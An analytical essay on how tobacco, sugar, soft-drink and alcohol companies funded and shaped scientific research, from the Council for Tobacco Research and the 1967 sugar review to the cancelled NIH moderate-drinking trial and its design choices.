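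The Council's figure and its critics' figure can both be right, depending on what counts as research on smoking. A broad count includes studies of how cells become cancerous, since smoke makes cells cancerous. But such a study could not help a smoker in 1958 decide whether to quit. Researchers needed to follow smokers over time or test the smoke itself to inform that decision.

Companies did some of that work in private. By 1959 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had recorded some thirty polycyclic hydrocarbons, compounds that form when things burn. Eight of them caused cancer in mouse skin. Little was telling the public that tobacco tar contained no known carcinogens. He may not have seen Rodgman's results, but R.J. Reynolds, which helped to pay for his programme, had them. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, Brown & Williamson scientists advised colleagues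 at British American Tobacco in the 1980s to stop pursuing certain subjects, including inhalation.

### The Council before legislators and juries

The Council publicized the research it funded. It sent its annual reports to the dean and library of every American medical school, to science writers and, until 1991, to members of professional medical societies. It also published *Tobacco and Health*, a newsletter for doctors and dentists whose circulation eventually passed 500,000. In 1985, institutions with Council grants included Harvard, Yale, Johns Hopkins and the University of California at Berkeley. The Council often helped fund projects that the National Institutes of Health or the American Cancer Society also supported. Joanne Luoto, who directed the federal Office of Smoking and Health, told Wolinsky that the Council was "buying legitimacy" when it mixed its money with theirs.

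In March 1983 a House subcommittee held hearings on cigarette warning labels. At least nine researchers who had received Council money presented statements. One of them, Sheldon Sommers, the Council's scientific director, testified that smoking had not been scientifically established as a cause of cancer, cardiovascular disease or emphysema. The US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer.

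Lawyers saw the value of such witnesses early on. In 1958 the companies set up the Tobacco Institute to handle more aggressive publicity. Its counsel explained that the industry's lawyers had especially liked the idea because they saw Little as a potential witness and did not want him making public statements that could compromise him in court. McAllister, who joined the staff later, testified at seven trials and gave depositions in more than 20 cases. A long list of grants to famous universities helped answer the accusation that companies had avoided the question. Jurors could not tell from the total spent or the universities' names how many of the grants had paid for research on cigarettes.

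In a 1972 memo, which SourceWatch reproduces from the racketeering judgment, Tobacco Institute public relations specialist Fred Panzer described the wider plan to the institute's president. He called it a "holding strategy" that consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Encouraging scientific research was one element of the strategy. Joseph Cullen, deputy director of the National Cancer Institute, gave Wolinsky a plausible explanation for why this worked. Research always leads to more research, so even a study with bad news for cigarettes let the companies keep saying that major questions remained unanswered.

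### Stress as a rival explanation

Hans Selye, an endocrinologist, made the term "stress" widely known through his experiments on rats. For *The "father of stress" meets "big tobacco"* (2011), Petticrew and Lee searched the tobacco industry's documents and found that it had funded him extensively. Lawyers then used his research in court to argue that smoking did not cause heart disease or cancer. According to Microwave News' *Hans Selye*, Petticrew and Lee cite a 1966 memo in which William Shinn, an attorney at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, argued that Selye could be useful. In 1977, Selye and the psychologist Hans Eysenck appeared in an industry film that presented smoking's role in cancer as controversial, according to Mind Hacks' *The concept of stress, sponsored by Big Tobacco* (2014).

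Research on stress suited the tobacco companies because stress could plausibly explain part of the evidence against cigarettes. If people under stress smoke more, and stress also makes them ill, smokers will be ill more often even if cigarettes are harmless. But showing that stress causes heart disease doesn't show that smoking does not, since a disease can have more than one cause. To show that, a researcher would have to compare smokers with non-smokers under equal stress and find no difference in their rates of disease, which a study that measures only stress cannot do.

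Stress was already a very unlikely explanation for smokers' higher rate of lung cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out that any hidden cause would have to be at least as strongly associated with the disease as smoking was. If smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, stress can account for that only if highly stressed people get it at least ten times as often as calm people. Nobody had found a factor that strong. Smoking multiplies the risk of heart disease by much less, so stress was a more credible alternative explanation for that disease, and a lawyer could call a scientist to testify truthfully that it mattered.

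The case also shows that funders of distraction research can shape a scientist's conclusions as well as choose his subject. Petticrew told WRVO (2014) that industry lawyers vetted the content of Selye's papers, agreed their wording and suggested points for him to make. He also said in WGBH's *The Secret History Behind the Science of Stress* (2014) that Type A personality, the idea that driven and impatient people are prone to heart disease, is "to a large extent a construct of the tobacco industry". That probably goes too far, because companies can pay for a great deal of research on an idea without having invented it.

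The Tobacco Institute's newspaper, the *Tobacco Observer*, reported this sort of work to journalists and members of Congress, once under the headline "Stress Called Malady Of Decade". In a commentary printed with Wolinsky's article, the physician Alan Blum wrote that the *Observer* praised research on stress, diet and air pollution while dwelling on the limits of research on smoking. The *Observer* seldom disclosed which of its experts had received Council money.

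Companies can also use sound papers to influence a conference. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) describes how Japan Tobacco had about 40 scientists present "neutral" papers at a 1987 world conference on smoking and health in Japan to "change the very nature and tone" of the event.

### The case for the Council

Much of the science was good, and many of the scientists were independent. The Council helped fund Baruj Benacerraf's work on immunity, which won a Nobel Prize. Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist at the Kaiser Foundation Research Institute in California, told Wolinsky that his group had worried about interference but met none. The group published several studies that found harm from tobacco. Even the American Cancer Society's press director called the Council legitimate and said it seemed to be promoting good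 research. The Council funded about 40% of its applicants when many parts of the National Institutes of Health funded 20%, so it probably kept some worthwhile laboratories going.

All this is good evidence that the Council did not buy results from its ordinary grantees, but it does not answer the complaint about distraction, which concerns the questions the Council neglected and the way the companies talked about the ones it studied. The Council's response to outside research is more revealing. In 1959 the Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, published a review that named smoking as the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer. Little replied that the review relied almost entirely on old reports, though Burney had also reviewed recent laboratory and clinical work. Hill & Knowlton had learned of the contents in advance and gave reporters the industry's comments in time for their stories. People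 who wanted to know whether smoking caused lung cancer might have disagreed with Burney, but they would hardly have organised a rebuttal before the review appeared.

Another defence is that scientists are responsible for how they use money, not for where it came from. The biologist Sydney Brenner took this position in the 1990s, when his Molecular Sciences Institute depended on Philip Morris money. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reports his assurance that the company attached no conditions. The institute was incorporated in 1995 as the "Philip Morris Institute for Molecular Sciences", and Brenner said that dropping the company's name was part of an effort to remove any suspicion. The original name suggests how a company can benefit from research it does not control. Fredrick Stare, who founded Harvard's nutrition department, had accepted Council grants in the 1950s but told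 Wolinsky he would now refuse them, except for research on tobacco as a food, because they would improve the image of an industry that was killing so many people.

The Council perhaps did little harm to science itself. Its annual budget in 1985 was $9 million, compared with billions for the National Institutes of Health, and other scientists established the dangers of smoking without its help. It probably did more harm to what smokers, legislators and jurors believed about a question that scientists had largely settled.

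### Dissolution and the racketeering judgment

The Council stopped approving grants in the spring of 1997. That June its member companies agreed with a group of state attorneys general to support federal legislation that would dissolve it, but Congress did not pass the law. The companies agreed to dissolve it anyway when they settled Minnesota's lawsuit in May 1998, and the Master Settlement Agreement later that year required the same. The Council formally dissolved on 6 November 1998 and paid out the last of its grants by the end of March 1999. Dozens of scientists kept asking it for money, and McAllister produced a letter from 2003 turning one of them down.

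The federal government's case took longer. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the trial judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most, though not all, of the areas the government alleged. She found that they had falsely denied, distorted and minimised the dangers of smoking for decades.

Brandt dated the scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer to the 1950s, while Kessler held that there was none until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. If she was right, Little's doubts in 1955 were less eccentric than they look now. But she also found that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence during those years while publicly denying it.

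Kessler imposed only minor sanctions and complained that an appeals court had limited her options, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But she forbade the companies to recreate the Council or its sister bodies in form or function, and ordered them to publish corrective statements about their products. An appeals court upheld part of her judgment in 2009 and struck out part. After years of appeals, the statements ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

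### Tobacco research funding since 1998

Long before the judgment, Philip Morris had replaced the Council with its own External Research Program, which opened in 2000 and spent about $200 million over eight years on some 470 proposals. Japan's Smoking Research Foundation dates from 1986. *An analysis of research grants allocated to researchers* (Shiga, Nakagawasai and colleagues, 2024) examined the grants the foundation made in 2018 with Japan Tobacco's money.

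The largest successor is the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International set up in 2017 with close to $1 billion. Its stated purpose includes supporting medical, agricultural and scientific research. Matthes and colleagues call it an industry front group, and some universities that refuse tobacco money also refuse the foundation's. In 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking, and it says it no longer accepts tobacco industry money.

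The foundation's subject is harder to judge than the Council's. Tobacco companies now sell e-cigarettes and devices that heat tobacco without burning it, and research on whether smokers should switch to them could save lives. A study may correctly report that smokers who switch take in fewer toxic chemicals, but this does not show that the product is harmless to a teenager who would otherwise have used nothing. A sponsor that paid only for studies of smokers who switch would leave the risk to that teenager unexamined.

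Industry research on the new products has familiar weaknesses. Matthes and colleagues cite reviews that found industry-sponsored e-cigarette trials were neither completely nor transparently reported, and that authors' financial conflicts of interest were associated with favourable findings. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* describes a 2017 review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% reached conclusions favourable to the industry and none reached unfavourable ones. In 2021 the e-cigarette maker Juul paid the *American Journal of Health Behavior* for a special issue of 11 Juul-funded studies.

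*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest count, identifying 3,186 papers with declared tobacco industry funding between 2008 and January 2022. The annual number rose from 166 in 2009 to 413 in 2021. Chemistry was the most common subject, while public and occupational health made up less than 2% of the subject labels. The resemblance to the Council's avoidance of direct questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a manufacturer has ordinary reasons to study the chemistry of its product, and China's state tobacco company, which had no part in the Council, funded 37% of the papers. The search also relied on tobacco companies' names, so it would have missed papers that named only the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World as their funder.

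Tobacco companies still go to conferences. Matthes and colleagues counted 213 scientific events that British American Tobacco or Philip Morris International attended between 2012 and 2021. The companies presented posters at more than half of them and gave talks at nearly a third, but rarely sponsored them. Toxicology meetings were the most common, and about one event in nine was medical. The count relies on the companies' own websites, which omitted at least one sponsorship.

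Research on smoke-free products is easier to defend if tobacco companies really intend to stop selling cigarettes. In February 2026, Levy, Travis and Cummings published a paper on marketing spending subtitled "are cigarette companies really shifting away from cigarettes?" The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation lists it in its *Tobacco Industry Influence Bibliography*, along with a November 2025 analysis by Jun and colleagues of industry influence on global conversations about tobacco harm reduction.

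## The sugar industry and commissioned reviews

The Council for Tobacco Research paid for hundreds of laboratory projects over four decades. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation paid for a review article, which cost much less. A review needs no patients, animals or new data, because reviewers read other scientists' published work and judge what it shows as a whole. Officials and doctors may well read a review instead of the dozens of papers on diet that it summarizes. A sponsor that influences a review can therefore affect how people understand studies it never funded, including those that found harm.

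Bias in a review can also be hard to spot because every study has flaws and reviewers must decide which ones matter. In the mid-1960s, before systematic reviews, most reviewers combined published findings with their own expert opinion.

### The 1967 reviews

Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016), in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, used the foundation's internal documents to reconstruct how it commissioned a literature review. In the 1950s, some scientists began to suspect that sugar contributed to heart disease. The foundation's first project on the subject was this review, written by three Harvard nutrition researchers, Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare, and published in two parts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. The foundation set the review's objective, contributed articles to include and received drafts. It paid $6,500, or about $49,000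 in 2018 money, according to The Verge's *Inside the fight over the sugar conspiracy*. The published review did not disclose the foundation's funding or role.

The Harvard reviewers named fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sucrose, or table sugar. Kearns and her colleagues accuse them of a double standard across population studies, experiments and research on biological mechanisms, saying they judged studies of sugar more harshly than studies of fat with the same flaws.

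The reviewers reported that rats fed starch had lower blood cholesterol than rats fed sucrose. An antibiotic raised cholesterol in the starch-fed rats but not the sucrose-fed ones, which suggested that gut bacteria were involved. Yet the reviewers concluded that animal studies had little value for judging sugar's risk to the heart. Many scientists would agree about rats, but the foundation soon paid for a rat study on the same question.

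The choice of measurement mattered too. Hegsted's own trial had found that sugar and starch had the same effect on cholesterol. Much of the later case against sugar concerns triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. A reviewer who looked only at cholesterol could report every result correctly and still make sugar seem safer than a review of both measures would.

### The historians' objection

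The public health historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) argued in *Was there ever really a “sugar conspiracy”?* that other scholars had "overextended the analogy of the tobacco industry playbook". They thought the sugar industry's critics had judged people in the 1960s by later standards and misread the order of events, though they did not defend the industry.

They first point out that journals at the time did not require authors to disclose who had paid them. Food companies funded research widely, including work by scientists on both sides of the argument over fat and sugar. The Harvard researchers' silence about their funding was so ordinary for the period, although it left readers as uninformed as deliberate concealment would have.

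Their second argument is that the reviewers already held their views before the sugar industry paid them. According to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*, Hegsted's group had just finished a study showing that saturated fat from foods such as butter raised cholesterol, while sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had funded that study and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry later learned of the findings and paid the group to review the literature. If Hegsted had adjusted his conclusions to suit his sponsors, the dairy-funded study should have been more favorable to butter.

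Hegsted's later career also makes him a poor example of a bought scientist. He was the main editor of the 1977 *Dietary Goals for the United States*, which recommended that Americans eat 40% less sugar because of its link with tooth decay and possibly diabetes. The Reagan administration dismissed him from his work on dietary guidelines after his advice on fat angered the beef industry.

Stare's independence is less clear. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* dates the industry's funding of both Stare and Ancel Keys, a leading proponent of the theory that fat causes heart disease, to 1944. Sugar money may therefore have influenced Stare's opinions in 1965. But at least one of the early Harvard grants was for research on tooth decay, and the historians base their argument mainly on Hegsted and his data.

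The historians also trace the low-fat consensus to other sources. The American Heart Association had already advised all Americans to limit saturated fat, based on metabolic experiments and the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of residents of a Massachusetts town. Far fewer experts thought sugar caused heart disease, and they had less evidence. An unbiased review in 1967 would probably have left most official advice unchanged.

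Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and colleagues (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that Hegsted's beliefs and his other sponsors had no bearing on whether his review was biased, and that they had never concluded that the review meaningfully shaped dietary science and policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered in the same issue of *Science* that members of the group had made a similar claim to journalists, including that the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They also argued that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the sugar industry's money.

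The two sides are partly answering different questions. Comparing the review with the studies it covers can reveal a double standard, even if the authors were sincere. Determining whether the money caused it would require knowing what the same authors would have written without the money, and their earlier work suggests they would have written something similar. Johns said in a 2018 online question session, *Science AMA Series*, that he had never taken sugar industry money and that the article had no outside funding.

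The evidence still shows that a trade group secretly commissioned a review of its own product, set the aim and saw drafts before publication. The Sugar Association, the American industry's trade body, conceded that the foundation should have been more transparent but maintained that "sugar does not have a unique role in heart disease", according to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*. The double standard remains a serious criticism of the review. There is much weaker support for the popular claim that sugar money turned American dietary advice against fat. More plausibly, the foundation found respected scientists whose results already suited it and paid them to make their case in a leading journal.

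### Project 259

After the review, the foundation paid for an experiment on gut bacteria. John Hickson, its vice president of research, had written to Hegsted in 1965 about the possibility that starch, unlike sugar, changed what gut bacteria produced, which might explain why some trials had found that the two affected cholesterol differently. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reports that the foundation gave W.F.R. Pover, of the University of Birmingham in England, $29,304 between June 1968 and September 1970 to investigate. This was more than four times what it had paid for the Harvard review.

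Pover used rats raised in isolators, which kept them free of gut bacteria. He fed them a high-sugar diet and measured their triglycerides. His next planned step was to expose the same rats to ordinary bacteria while still feeding them sugar. If their triglycerides rose, the bacteria would be the likely cause.

In August 1970 he reported that triglycerides had fallen sharply in the germ-free rats, with no overlap between their levels and those of rats on a standard feed. The remaining work would take about 18 weeks, roughly 12 more than his funding covered. In September, Hickson told industry executives that the project's value was "nil", and the foundation did not extend the grant. Kearns and her co-authors found no published results from the project.

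An early side experiment had produced another awkward finding. Compared with rats on the standard feed, rats fed sugar had less of a substance in their urine that inhibits beta-glucuronidase, an enzyme other researchers had linked to bladder cancer. In its report, the foundation called this "one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference" between rats fed sucrose and rats fed starch. The timing was bad for the industry. In October 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, from its list of foods generally recognised as safe, because rats fed large amounts had developed bladder tumours.

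Pover's result fell far short of showing that sugar causes cancer. He had measured a substance in urine and had not found tumours. The standard feed also contained soybeans, fish meal and yeast, so starch was not the only difference between the diets. In August 1970 he had not yet tested the starch diet in his main experiment.

It is also unclear why Pover never published. He may have failed to find another funder, or he may have finished the work and found the results unpublishable. There is no evidence that the foundation forbade him to publish. But it had paid for 27 months and then declined to pay for the last 12 weeks, knowing that he had no new funder. Hickson was assessing which projects had given the industry useful information, and he may have meant only that this one had not. A sponsor can keep an unwelcome result out of the literature by declining to fund the end of a study, without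 asking a scientist to hide anything.

### The 1971 National Caries Program

Tooth decay was a harder problem for the industry, which could not plausibly deny that sugar contributed to it. In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to eradicate decay within a decade. Scientists there had identified a type of bacterium that uses sucrose to make dextran, a sticky substance that helps it cling to teeth. Another was developing an animal test to rank foods by how much decay they caused, and sugary foods were likely to do badly.

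Kearns and colleagues showed in their study of the programme that the industry still preferred remedies that let people keep eating sugar. Between 1967 and 1970 the Sugar Research Foundation contributed $12,000 to Project 269, a search for a vaccine against tooth decay and an enzyme to break up dextran. Chocolate and confectionery companies provided most of the project's $120,000 annual budget. Bertram Cohen, who ran the project at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, tested the treatments on monkeys. In 1968 a *Montreal Gazette* article described a plan to mix the enzyme with sugar for use on cakes and desserts. The article credited a charitable foundation with funding the building that housed the monkeys but did not mention the sugar and confectionery companies.

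In October 1969 the industry foundation held its own expert meeting on tooth decay. Eight of the nine members of the committee choosing the government's research priorities attended. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had helped to identify sucrose as the worst sugar for teeth. The foundation then sent the institute a report with its recommendations, and the institute reused 78% of the report in its 1971 call for research proposals. The industry wrote or closely inspired 40% of the lines describing the government's priorities (110 of 274).

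The call left out a standard test for ranking foods by the decay they cause. Even the industry's own panel had recommended studying the question, and nobody at a government workshop in March 1970 had opposed developing one. Basil Bibby, who sat on the government committee, recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved only "one or two small research grants" on food and decay.

The shared text proves that the industry helped write the priorities, but it doesn't show who first decided against restricting sugar. In September 1969, before the industry's expert meeting, the institute's scientific director, Richard Greulich, said at an industry symposium that eliminating sucrose was "not practical as a public health measure". Officials may have reached that opinion on their own, since advice to give up sweets has seldom worked well. As with Hegsted, the industry may have found people who already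 agreed with it.

Among the alternatives to eating less sugar, fluoride treatments and protective sealants worked, but dextran-splitting mouth rinses and phosphates added to food did not. By 1980 tooth decay among American children had fallen by more than 30% in under a decade, but 64% of children still had some decay. The institute did not begin work on a standard test for foods until 1977. A year later the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising decay-causing foods to children. Lobbying was a major reason the proposal failed, but the lack of an agreed test also weakened it.

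Robert Hockett was the Sugar Research Foundation's first scientific director before the Tobacco Industry Research Committee hired him in 1954 as Little's associate director. According to *Private Interests and the Start of Fluoride-Supplemented High-Carbohydrate Nutritional Guidelines*, he reported while working for the sugar industry that most people blamed sugar for tooth decay, obesity and diabetes, and he considered tooth decay the most important of these. In *That Time Big Tobacco Hired a Sugar Researcher*, Mustain suggests that the sugar industry started the playbook that tobacco companies later followed. This is chronologically possible, since the sugar foundation was 11 years older than the tobacco committee. But Hill & Knowlton had proposed the tobacco programme before Hockett arrived, so his appointment is only weak evidence that the idea came from the sugar industry.

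### Coca-Cola and research on exercise

Drinks companies have a similar interest in what scientists say about sugar. In 2015 *The New York Times* reported that Coca-Cola had paid scientists to draw attention away from the link between sugary drinks and obesity. One group the company supported, the Global Energy Balance Network, emphasised exercise. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community* (2018) used an internal industry document to examine what Coca-Cola hoped to gain from such funding.

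Coca-Cola disclosed much more than the Sugar Research Foundation had, though not always promptly. The network's website did not at first name the company as a funder. By contrast, the International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment, which examined children's exercise, sleep and diet in 12 countries, named Coca-Cola as its funder in its published papers.

Readers who know who funded a paper can treat it with more caution and check whether other scientists agree. Disclosure helps much less when research on inactivity is used to draw attention away from sugar, because inactivity really can contribute to weight gain. In a 2016 commentary republished by Portside, the nutrition scientist Marion Nestle wrote that disclosing funding "helps but is not sufficient".

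## The cancelled NIH drinking trial and study designs that favour the sponsor

The results of a company-funded trial may not show whether the money affected it. Researchers can assign patients at random, record every event accurately and publish everything, and still favour the sponsor through decisions they made before the trial began. Design bias is a choice of participants, duration, comparison or outcome that makes the sponsor's preferred result more likely. For example, researchers might plan a study that is too short for a slow disease to appear.

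Design bias is hard to prove because every trial leaves something out, usually for a legitimate reason. A large trial of moderate drinking left a rare record of its planning. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, cancelled the trial in 2018 and released emails in which the planners discussed it with drinks companies.

### One drink a day or none

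Scientists had wanted a trial like this for years. Studies had linked moderate drinking to healthier hearts since 1974, but critics replied that many non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were already ill, which would make drinkers look healthier by comparison. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* (2019), co-written by Gerald Oppenheimer, one of the historians who disputed the "sugar conspiracy", traces this argument over four decades. It also cites the cautionary example of hormone replacement therapy, which seemed to protect women's hearts in many observational studies until a randomised trial found that it promoted heart disease.

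*The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Spiegelman, Lovato and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial's design. The researchers planned to enrol 7,800 people aged 50 or over with a high risk of cardiovascular disease. They would randomly assign half to have one drink a day of whatever kind they preferred and half to abstain, for an average of six years. A trial of that size would have had a better than 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall in its main outcome.

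The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the part of the NIH that funds alcohol research, expected to contribute $20 million to the trial over ten years. Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard agreed to pay most of the rest. Healio's *NIH ends funding for study of moderate alcohol consumption, CV health* (2018) puts the private donations at $67.7 million. The companies gave the money to the Foundation for the NIH, a non-profit that raises private funds for the agency's research.

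### How the planners won the companies over

Kenneth Mukamal, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard, had been publishing evidence since 2001 that moderate drinking protects the heart. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) reports that the first approach to industry came in 2013, when two university researchers contacted Diageo about a possible trial. Dynomight's blog post *My Primal Scream of Rage* reconstructs how officials at the government's alcohol institute, who were not allowed to solicit company money, had outside researchers present the idea for them.

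The officials withheld information from some of their colleagues. In June 2013 one of them warned that a senior official due at a meeting "knows NOTHING about the possible funding source". Rabin, in *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking*, also describes a business plan that staff drew up that month. In it, they told companies that once the results were public, the companies could use them to support "whatever arguments and claims they choose". For a while the staff planned to call the trial "Cheers".

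In July the institute advertised a grant for planning the trial. An official had written that a tight timetable "would discourage other applicants". Another email described a private "vacation" in Boston that might include a day with friends who were writing an application. NIH headquarters refused an unusually short deadline, but Mukamal was still the only applicant.

Over the next two years, Mukamal and others presented the trial to drinks companies. Their slides called it "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". The presenters also told executives that doctors would need this level of evidence before they could recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet, Begley and Joseph (2018) report in *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*. On a call in December 2014, a representative of the drinks company Suntory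 asked whether the researchers would publish unfavourable results. Mukamal said they would, but added that they were not enrolling people at high risk of breast cancer.

In February 2015, three years before the trial enrolled anyone, Mukamal and officials edited an email to an industry group so that it read "one of the important findings will be showing that moderate drinking is safe". A scientist can expect a certain result and still run a fair trial, but the planners were offering their expectation to the companies as a reason to fund this one.

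Mukamal won the main grant in 2016. The following year he told *The New York Times* that his team had had "literally no contact" with the industry while planning the trial. Enrolment began on 5 February 2018. On 17 March the newspaper published an investigation, based partly on emails and travel records, that described the meetings with companies. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, ordered an inquiry three days later, and the agency suspended enrolment on 10 May. On 15 June Collins accepted a working group's recommendation to end the trial.

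The NIH counted 105 people as enrolled. Spiegelman and colleagues later reported that they had randomised only 32 and that another 70 had passed screening. The institute and the private donors had already spent $15.8 million.

The NIH (2018) later listed five reasons for stopping the trial. Four concerned how officials had courted the industry and steered the grant to Mukamal, and the fifth concerned the trial's design. The agency might therefore have cancelled the trial even if its design had been perfect.

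### How the design could miss harm

The working group objected that, as designed, "the trial could show benefits while missing harms". One problem was the main outcome, which combined death from any cause with a person's first non-fatal heart attack, first non-fatal ischaemic stroke (the kind caused by a blocked blood vessel), hospital stay for angina or procedure to open blocked arteries. It left out heart failure, which alcohol may make more likely.

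Trials often combine outcomes because each may be too rare to study alone. But the result then depends on which outcomes the researchers include. The figures below are for an invented trial with 4,000 people in each group, in which nobody has more than one event.

| Invented example | Abstainers | Drinkers | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke, angina, artery procedure or death | 400 | 340 | 0.85 |
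| Non-fatal heart failure | 100 | 160 | 1.60 |
| All of these events | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |

A daily drink makes no difference to the total if the researchers include heart failure, but if they leave it out, drinkers have 15% fewer events, a gap that chance alone would produce only about one time in fifty. The researchers could then report as their main finding that a daily drink protects the heart. Every number in the paper would be correct, and a careful reader could still find the extra heart failure among the side effects.

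The real trial would also have recorded heart failure, cancer, injuries and alcohol use disorders as adverse effects of special interest. Its main outcome included all deaths, so it would have counted people who died of heart failure or cancer but missed those who developed these diseases and survived. The main outcome also left out non-fatal haemorrhagic stroke (stroke caused by bleeding), which the National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) associates with heavy drinking.

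Breast cancer raised a different problem, because it develops slowly and the small increase in risk from even one drink a day is hard to detect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the 7,800 participants were women and that 2% of the women who abstained developed breast cancer within six years. That would be 39 cases among 1,950 women. If drinking raised the risk by a tenth, there would be about 43 cases among the same number of drinkers. Chance would often produce a bigger difference. In 2016 the planners told grant reviewers that the study was "not powered to identify negative health effects".

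The choice of participants also made a result favourable to alcohol more likely. The trial would have enrolled people who were at least 75 or had a raised risk of cardiovascular disease, and excluded anyone with liver disease, a history of certain cancers or a family history of breast cancer. Dynomight, who wanted the trial to go ahead, concedes that this is the population to choose if you want alcohol to look good. There were also ordinary reasons for the choice. People at high risk of heart disease have more heart attacks, so a trial needs fewer participants, and asking a woman with a family history of breast cancer to drink every day would be hard to defend. The bias would have mattered most if companies had used the result to tell everyone that moderate drinking was safe.

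It is less clear how much of the design came from the companies. Mitchell and colleagues list 14 aspects of the trial that companies discussed with its planners, including whether breast cancer would be an outcome and how the researchers would communicate bad results. One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile. Carlsberg suggested sites in Russia, China and Denmark, and the trial did get a site in Copenhagen. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and companies "coproduced" the biased design.

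That may overstate the companies' part, since the published examples show more questions and reassurance than changes to the trial. But officials acknowledged that the trial was unlikely to happen without industry money. Researchers who depend on that money have a reason to propose a design companies will like, so the companies may not need to ask for one.

### The investigators' reply

After the cancellation, Mukamal replied that the investigators stood "fully and forcefully" behind the trial. He said private sponsors had given "no input or direction whatsoever" on the design and had not contacted the study's staff about it since the trial began. Three outside scientific panels and ten ethics boards had approved the protocol, which anyone could read. He argued that no trial can answer every question, and that this one was large enough to study deaths, cardiovascular disease and diabetes.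 It would also record heart failure and cancer, and it excluded the people most likely to be harmed.

Much of this is reasonable. The panels' approval is some evidence in the trial's favour, and so is the public protocol, because researchers who publish their plans in advance find it harder to change the analysis later. But Mukamal's emails show that he answered sponsors' questions and suggestions about the design for months, so it is hard to accept that they had no input. The panels may also not have known the trial's history when they approved it. Two new reviewers recruited by the NIH for the inquiry concluded, on methodological grounds alone, that the trial should not have gone ahead as designed.

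Dynomight makes a stronger case for saving the trial. Fabricating results would have taken a large conspiracy, because a separate university would have held the data and a monitoring board would have inspected them every six months. Mukamal had also published unwelcome results before. After observing that tea drinkers were less likely to die from heart attacks, he ran a randomised trial of black tea and reported that it did almost nothing. The participants in the drinking trial were also unusually likely to benefit from alcohol, so a neutral result would have suggested that alcohol harms the average person.

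With only 32 people randomised, the NIH could have appointed another lead investigator and added heart failure to the main outcome at little cost. Detecting effects on cancer would have taken many more participants or years, and therefore much more money. Even a repaired trial would have faced the working group's doubt that anyone would find its results "actionable or believable". The NIH had good reason to stop the trial, but Dynomight is right that it never publicly weighed what scientists would lose.

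### What the foundation did and did not prevent

George Koob, the alcohol institute's director, had assured *The New York Times* in 2017 that the money came with "no strings attached" and that donors had no say in the study. The Foundation for the NIH was supposed to guarantee this by acting as an intermediary between the companies and the scientists. It provided some protection. In their 2020 paper, which Dynomight quotes, the investigators state that the companies agreed to have no contact with them after committing funding, and to receive no data before the public did. There is no evidence that the companies broke either promise.

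But most of the important decisions came earlier. A firewall, in which a sponsor pays but has no say over questions, researchers, analysis or publication, has to be in place before researchers choose the question and the design. Here the companies had discussed both with the likely lead investigator before they signed anything. The foundation could not stop these conversations because it did not know about them. MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies* quotes the working group's finding that senior staff appeared to have deliberately kept the foundation unaware of their efforts.

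The companies could also still withdraw their funding. Anheuser-Busch InBev did so shortly before the working group reported, in a letter to the foundation's president. According to KFF Health News' *Beer Giant Pulls Funding Pledge For NIH Study*, the brewer said the controversy threatened the study's credibility. That may well have been its real reason, but a sponsor that can withdraw from a ten-year trial has influence over it even if it never talks to the scientists.

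Passing the money through a foundation can also hide where it came from. The 2013 business plan proposed that publications credit NIH grants and not the original donors. The investigators did explain the brewers' and distillers' role in their 2020 paper, under "sponsorship", but the separate funding statement lists only an NIH grant. Anyone who sorted studies by their funding statements would have classed this one as publicly funded.

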